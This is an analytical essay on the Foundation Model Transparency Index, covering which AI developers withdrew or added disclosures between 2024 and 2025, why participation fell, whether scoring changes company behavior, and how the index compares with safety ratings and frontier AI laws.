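Meta lost eight upstream points, 13 model points and eight downstream points between 2024 and 2025. It had published a detailed technical report on Llama 2, the flagship model assessed for its first two scores, but released none for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues connect such losses to a broader shift in AI from a research field to a commercial market. That explanation fits Meta, whose earlier disclosures resembled academic publishing, but it can't be general, because IBM and Writer are also commercial companies and both disclosed much more than before.

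### Disclosures that companies withdrew

To remove the effect of new questions and new companies, Wan and colleagues also compared what the returning companies wrote about particular subjects in each edition. Nine indicators stayed the same and nine companies returned, which gives 81 pairs of answers from 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues do not report how many of these pairs improved or worsened. They give examples instead, some on subjects where the indicators had changed.

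| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Energy and carbon | 570–760 megawatt-hours; 200–300 tons of CO2 equivalent | No figures, only a reference to its suppliers' sustainability programs |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Enforcing its usage policy | Human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans | A note that the model can refuse to use its image tool |
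| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Behavior it restricts in the model | Three categories, with examples | Nothing comparable |
| Amazon | Versions of the model | Version labels, notice of new releases and time to migrate | No published protocol, though each model has a lifecycle stage |
| Mistral | Weights | Open | Closed |

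In most of these cases, the company published a fact about an older model but not the equivalent for its successor. The older fact usually remains public. For example, AI21 Labs' figure of 1.2 trillion training tokens for Jurassic-2 is still public, but the company has not disclosed how much data it used to train Jamba-1.6.

AI21 Labs and OpenAI are the clearest examples. AI21 Labs had already worked out how to estimate its energy use, so it could presumably have done so again. OpenAI had named Microsoft as its compute provider a year earlier without any obvious harm to its business, and naming a compute provider is one of the easiest disclosures in the upstream domain.

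The hardware example is weaker, because Meta replaced one useful figure with another. Amazon's change is also only partial.

Mistral's lower score reflects its choice of flagship as much as its disclosure policy. The weights of Mistral 7B remained available after the company named the closed Medium 3 as its flagship. But the change of model doesn't explain the whole drop, because Mistral also went from 15 upstream points to none, and a company with a closed model can still describe its data and computing, as Writer did.

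Some developers later gave vaguer answers without losing points. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between the two suppliers.

These examples show that several large developers stopped disclosing information they had recently disclosed. The authors were looking for illustrations and do not report a complete count, so the examples are not evidence of how common this was. IBM gained 12 upstream points over the same period, so a full comparison would also include many new disclosures.

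### Fewer companies willing to write reports

Participation fell more sharply than the scores did. In 2024, 74% of the developers the team approached agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. The team approached more companies in 2025, including several that had never been in the index, so part of the decline could reflect a less willing group. Separating the companies that were in the 2024 edition from those that were not gives a clearer picture.

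| Companies approached | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in the previous edition | 8 of 10 | 7 of 11 |
| Not scored in the previous edition | 6 of 9 | 0 of 11 |

*The 2025 figures leave out one company that Wan and colleagues do not name.*

The larger change was among companies that had not been in the previous edition. In 2024, two-thirds of such companies agreed to take part, including IBM, Microsoft and Mistral, but in 2025 none did. Of the 11 that refused or did not reply in 2025, three (01.AI, Cohere and xAI) had also declined in 2024. The other eight, including Apple, Nvidia and Alibaba, had not been on the 2024 list.

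Four companies that the team is known to have approached in both years wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. Anthropic may not have cooperated less. Its staff discussed the provisional scores with the team at length, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company's overall effort rose or fell. Microsoft and Stability AI have no 2025 score, so the index cannot show whether they also stopped disclosing information they had published in 2024.

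## Whether scoring makes developers disclose more

The index team hopes to make AI developers more transparent by scoring them. This can work only if developers care how they rank, publish more to improve their rank, and publish information that is true and useful. Somebody also has to use that information to change what developers do. The evidence that some developers care about their rank is reasonably good, but the evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

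In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they expected the index to draw the attention of journalists, customers and investors, who can press for more disclosure. They also expected it to give companies concrete targets and to strengthen the position of employees who already want their company to disclose more. In the same paper, they acknowledged that it is very hard to establish why companies change, because companies rarely explain their decisions and several pressures usually act at once.

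### Which developers care about their rank

Several companies have involved senior people in the project, but this doesn't guarantee disclosure. Wan and colleagues thank staff at ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, including the chief executives of Writer and Mistral. Writer scored 72, while Mistral did not write a report and earned no upstream points.

In 2024, some developers told the team that they were taking part because their customers had asked about transparency. This is the most direct evidence of why developers take part, though Bommasani and colleagues do not say how many gave this reason.

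Refusals are harder to interpret. Some of the 16 companies that did not write a report in 2025 may not care about their rank, while others may have expected a low score and avoided being ranked to protect their reputation.

The team scores some companies that never agreed to take part, which makes staying out less attractive. The next edition may show whether a low score has any effect on such a company, such as xAI.

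### Disclosures that the index prompted

Some information almost certainly became public because the team asked for it. During the 2024 process, AI21 Labs published its first model card (a standard document describing a model), for Jurassic-2. Stability AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha made major changes to their model cards. Aleph Alpha also disclosed that all its data workers were its own employees in Germany, protected by German labor law. The company Writer reported for the first time that building its model had emitted 207 tons of CO2 equivalent.

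Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new disclosures in 2025 about measures against the theft of model weights. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing on this subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures.

The share of companies with something public rose from 31% to 62%, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups. The two studies may also have applied different standards, and a developer can earn the index's point by saying that it takes no such measures. A list of companies that had published nothing until the index's researchers asked would be much better evidence.

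The example weakens the security argument for secrecy. Anthropic and Google withhold other information partly for security reasons, but both earned this point. Wan and colleagues reasonably conclude that a company can describe its protections in this much detail with little or no loss of security.

A better test of the index's influence would compare developers it had already scored with similar developers it had not. Bommasani and colleagues took this idea from research on face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had narrowed these gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original ones. This suggests that public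 criticism led the three companies to improve their systems.

In the 2024 index, developers that had been scored before did not score clearly higher than newcomers. The eight with a 2023 score averaged 58.3, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5. But the newcomers could read the 100 questions and the 2023 results before they wrote their reports, so the index may have influenced them too. The averages could therefore be close because the index led both groups to disclose more or because it had no effect on either.

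Evidence from a similar project, Ranking Digital Rights, is more encouraging. The project scores technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study of it by Kogen, who read its internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews with AI developers would be more informative than another year of scores.

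Any effect the index had in 2024 did not last for every company, since some later stopped publishing the kinds of information they had given the index's team.

### How far business customers explain the scores

Wan and colleagues explain companies' incentives to disclose mainly by who their customers are. In 2025, companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two classed as consumer-focused, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The difference was largest in the upstream domain, where companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others.

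A company is classified as serving both consumers and businesses if it has a consumer app in the Google Play Store and sells access to its flagship model through its own API. A company with only the API counts as a business seller, and one with only the app counts as consumer-focused. This rule is objective but crude. Amazon counts as a business seller despite its large consumer business, and Meta counts as consumer-focused although other companies build products on its Llama models.

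The explanation is plausible, because a business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks, while few people would choose a chatbot app for its data sources. IBM advertises its Granite models to businesses by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data.

But business customers do not need public disclosure, because a supplier can answer their questions privately, as some developers already do. Customer demand explains why a company collects the information, and perhaps why it advertises its transparency, but it doesn't fully explain why the company publishes the information.

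The way companies entered the index also exaggerates the business sellers' lead. All four business sellers volunteered and wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, while only three of the other nine companies did. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, declined and has no score. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, the business sellers still average 68 and the others 35.7, so the reporting method doesn't explain the whole gap. But the average of 68 includes only business sellers that agreed to take part, and those that declined might have scored much lower.

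A company's position in the market may also explain how much it discloses. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not compete to build the most powerful models, so they have fewer valuable secrets and more to gain from a reputation for openness. Amazon is a useful test because it sells to businesses but also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers that works on AI safety.

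| Mean score in 2025 | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sell mainly to businesses | 39.0 (Amazon) | 77.7 (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs) |
| Other business models | 38.3 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 20.8 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI) |

Amazon scored about the same as the other Forum members and far below the other companies that sell to businesses. Amazon is only one company, but its score suggests that having business customers is not enough to make a large developer transparent.

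### Why Forum members score in the middle

The five Forum members in the 2025 edition scored between 31 and 46. They placed fourth through seventh and ninth, with DeepSeek, a non-member, in eighth. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would fall within six consecutive places only about 3% of the time (41 of 1,287 combinations). Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, though grouping the companies in enough different ways would eventually produce a similar pattern by chance.

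Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies have reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. A very low score might embarrass a company that says it takes safety seriously. Above that level, disclosing more to raise the score may bring legal risk or help a competitor, and few customers will reward it.

This account fits the results, but it is hard to test. The team sends each company only its own provisional scores, so a company can't easily aim for the middle of a ranking it hasn't seen. The companies' similar circumstances could also explain the scores. Large developers have big legal departments that write detailed policies, which earn downstream points, and they have expensive models and want to keep secret how they built them. On average, Forum members scored slightly better than other companies in the downstream domain and considerably worse in the upstream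 domain, which fits this explanation.

Coordination through the Forum is a less likely cause. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates these disclosures, though they say it may coordinate how members meet commitments to governments. Meta's results also count against coordination, since Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70% of the indicators. The Forum does provide shared methods. Google endorses the Forum's method for measuring training compute but does not publish the resulting figure.

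### Gaming, publicity and paperwork

Even if the index makes companies publish more, they may publish the wrong things. Critics at EleutherAI invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A company that wants points will look for the text that is easiest to write and still earns them, and the public may learn very little from it.

Critics also warned of transparency-washing, in which a company uses disclosure as public relations and distracts people from its power and conduct. The founding paper reported that, for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer had earned the point. The critics argued that a company could therefore score 82 by copying what others had written. They expected more "propaganda papers", which praise a company's work without meaningful detail.

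Their third worry was cost. They called the index "mostly pay-to-win" because a rich company could hire people to write a document for every item on the list, while small companies and independent researchers could not. They argued that the index would therefore protect established firms. The critics would have preferred the team to work with developers on specific tools and policies instead of publishing a score.

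The 2024 results show some of the predicted behavior. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes disclosed only the least demanding items on a subject. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five evaluated the risk of unintentional harm and four the risk of deliberate misuse.

The prediction about money has held up less well. Wan and colleagues divide the 2025 companies into six established technology firms and seven startups. The published totals average 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the startups, but without IBM the established firms average only 30.2. Google, Amazon and Meta can easily afford staff to fill in the forms, yet each missed about 60 points or more. Many of those points evidently depend on more than staffing, because they require a company to disclose things like trade secrets or admissions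 that might help someone suing it.

Staff time still matters. One company declined in 2025 because its team was too busy to write a report. The critics were also right about independent research groups, which no longer appear in the index, though the index's team excluded them on purpose.

The founders listed most of these dangers in their first paper, and critics complained that they then ignored the dangers. The founders addressed the dangers in that paper by saying that transparency is "not a panacea" and helps only when outside experts, auditors and affected communities engage with it. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest work to other people.

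The 2025 revision, with its stricter standards, is a more practical response to gaming. The team kept only nine of the old questions unchanged, so a company that had tailored its documents to the 2024 list had to redo much of that work. Gaming the index takes more work when it is revised frequently, but it is also harder to tell whether companies have improved.

### IBM's 95 as a test case

IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 in the year that the index team first supplied example answers, and almost every IBM answer follows the format of the example. A skeptic could say that IBM gamed the index by copying the examples to earn points.

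However, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta had the same examples and averaged 36.5. A company can see from the format what to fill in, but it still needs a figure and permission to publish it. IBM earned six points that no other company did, and careful wording alone could not have earned them all. One, according to Stanford HAI, was for giving outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

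The format also helps readers. If ten developers put their risk test results directly into their reports, as IBM did, a customer could compare the results in a few minutes. Companies have filled in standard financial statements for decades, and hardly anyone regards the shared format as a trick. However, nobody systematically checks the developers' reports the way auditors check financial statements.

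There are minor signs of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A few of IBM's points came from answers that gave the public almost no information. The AI Accountability Lab also could not find the training data summaries that EU law seems to require for IBM's newer models. A company that cared about transparency for its own sake would presumably have published them.

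IBM's score looks much more like the result of useful standardization than of gaming. Few of its points are doubtful, and the figures on cost, energy and data would interest people who had never heard of the index. The score is weaker evidence that scoring changes companies in general, because only Writer and AI21 Labs scored anywhere near as high.

### When information gives people power

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford argued that people expect too much of transparency. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and understanding it does not give them the power to change it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the paper in arguing that organizations often keep bad practices unless public pressure or government scrutiny forces them to change.

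The index includes questions about crawler names and data workers' wages, and the answers to the first are easier to act on. A website owner can block a developer's crawler the same day they learn its name, but data workers who learn what a developer pays can do much less unless they have a union, a labor inspector or another employer to turn to. In 2024 Stability AI was the only developer that both reported using outside data workers and disclosed their wages. It did not reply to the team's invitation in 2025, so the team did not ask what had happened to those wages since.

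Allison-Hope and Wallace argued in September 2026 that companies should first identify who a disclosure is for and what decisions it might inform. They borrowed the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. Investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, while governments need to know about effects on society. Test results may help AI researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, and no single report can serve all these readers.

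The index is organized around what a company could disclose at each stage of a model's life, from raw data to final use. This makes it good for finding gaps, but a missing point doesn't show who needed the information or what they would have done with it. The team could add a likely user and decision to each indicator without changing any scores. Indicators for which it could name neither would be good candidates for removal.

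The documented uses are fairly few:

- **Buyers.** Requests from customers led some developers to take part in 2024. This shows that buyers wanted information, but not that any of them chose a model because of its score.
- **Journalists.** The first edition received coverage in the national press. Press attention may embarrass a company, though it is hard to trace a particular disclosure to an article.
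- **Lawmakers.** Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition was "incorporated into major AI policy efforts", naming the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress.

The claim that the index influenced lawmakers is the most important, but it comes from the team that produces the index, which does not identify the provisions it influenced. Legislators were already discussing transparency and could have reached similar requirements without the index. By 2025 the EU was also influencing the index, since the team aligned its questions on training data with the EU's template.

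Missing information can put pressure on a developer, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI reports that Google was considerably late in publishing the model's technical report and model card, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. Google had made a specific promise and visibly failed to keep it on time, and the lawmakers had the standing to demand an explanation. A low index score makes a failure to disclose visible, but it does not supply a promise or anyone with that standing.

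### Disclosure under legal pressure

Laws can require disclosure from companies that ignore a scorecard. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. The state can fine developers that violate it. New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) also have frontier AI laws. In late 2026, Congress was considering several frontier AI bills but had not passed any of them.

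The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, offers early evidence of how legal deadlines affect disclosure. As deadlines in the US and EU approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. xAI did so even though it had twice declined to take part in the transparency index and had earned no point for risk thresholds in 2025.

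The institute found that some of the new documents lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. xAI's framework doesn't connect a breach of a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A company can therefore comply on paper under a law much as it can under an index, although the law gives officials a text to enforce.

The EU's Code of Practice is a weaker test, because signing it is voluntary even though the AI Act is not. The eight companies that signed all or part of the Code averaged 45.0 on the 2025 index, and the five that did not averaged 33.8. IBM accounts for much of this difference, and without it the signatories averaged 37.9. The Code also came out in July 2025, after companies had written their reports, so signing it can't explain what those reports contained. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected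 how much companies disclosed.

They do see an effect on content. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the Code, to its safety framework. But Mistral, the only scored company based in the EU, signed the whole Code and still had the lowest score of any full signatory.

Frontier laws also cover a narrower range of subjects than the index. They concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they provide little information about subjects such as data workers' wages or a model's market share. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments could use their purchasing power to obtain more disclosure. A government that buys AI services could make disclosure a condition of the contract. This would avoid the objection that the state is compelling companies to speak, since a company that dislikes the terms need not bid, but it would have little effect on companies that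 do not want government business.

### Ratings that grade safety practice

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do about safety as well as what they disclose. The July 2026 edition of its rating covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

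Eight of the nine companies also appear in the 2025 transparency index.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

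The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. DeepSeek is the main exception, because it disclosed a fair amount about building its model but has published no safety framework.

The similarity partly results from how safety was scored, so it doesn't establish that transparent companies are also safer. Ten of the 37 safety indicators cover information sharing, and the experts relied mainly on public evidence for the rest. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret. The institute also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, so its scores can't show whether the most transparent developers are careful.

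A developer that fully discloses its largest military contracts can earn a point on the transparency index, but the safety experts may mark it down for having those contracts. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The transparency index cannot penalize such a change if the company publishes its new policy clearly.

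Grading conduct gets closer to what the public ultimately cares about, but the results depend more on who does the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that position and still run careful tests. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, whereas the transparency index publishes a reason for every point.

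Mistral told Axios that the safety rating penalizes open models, whose users can add the controls they need. It also described open, independently examined models as a check on the power of a few companies. The argument has some merit for safeguards, since a business may prefer to design its own. But it does not explain why Mistral earned no upstream points on the transparency index, where its flagship was a closed model.

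Other projects partly overlap with the index. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, which tracked what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, was last updated in September 2025. A rating can put little pressure on companies once the updates stop.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that five of the nine companies had completed it, compared with little or no interest at first, and said, "It shows that they care." However, the survey has only 35 questions, and completing it is one of the 37 indicators used for grading, so a company can improve its grade just by replying. xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not respond to this one.
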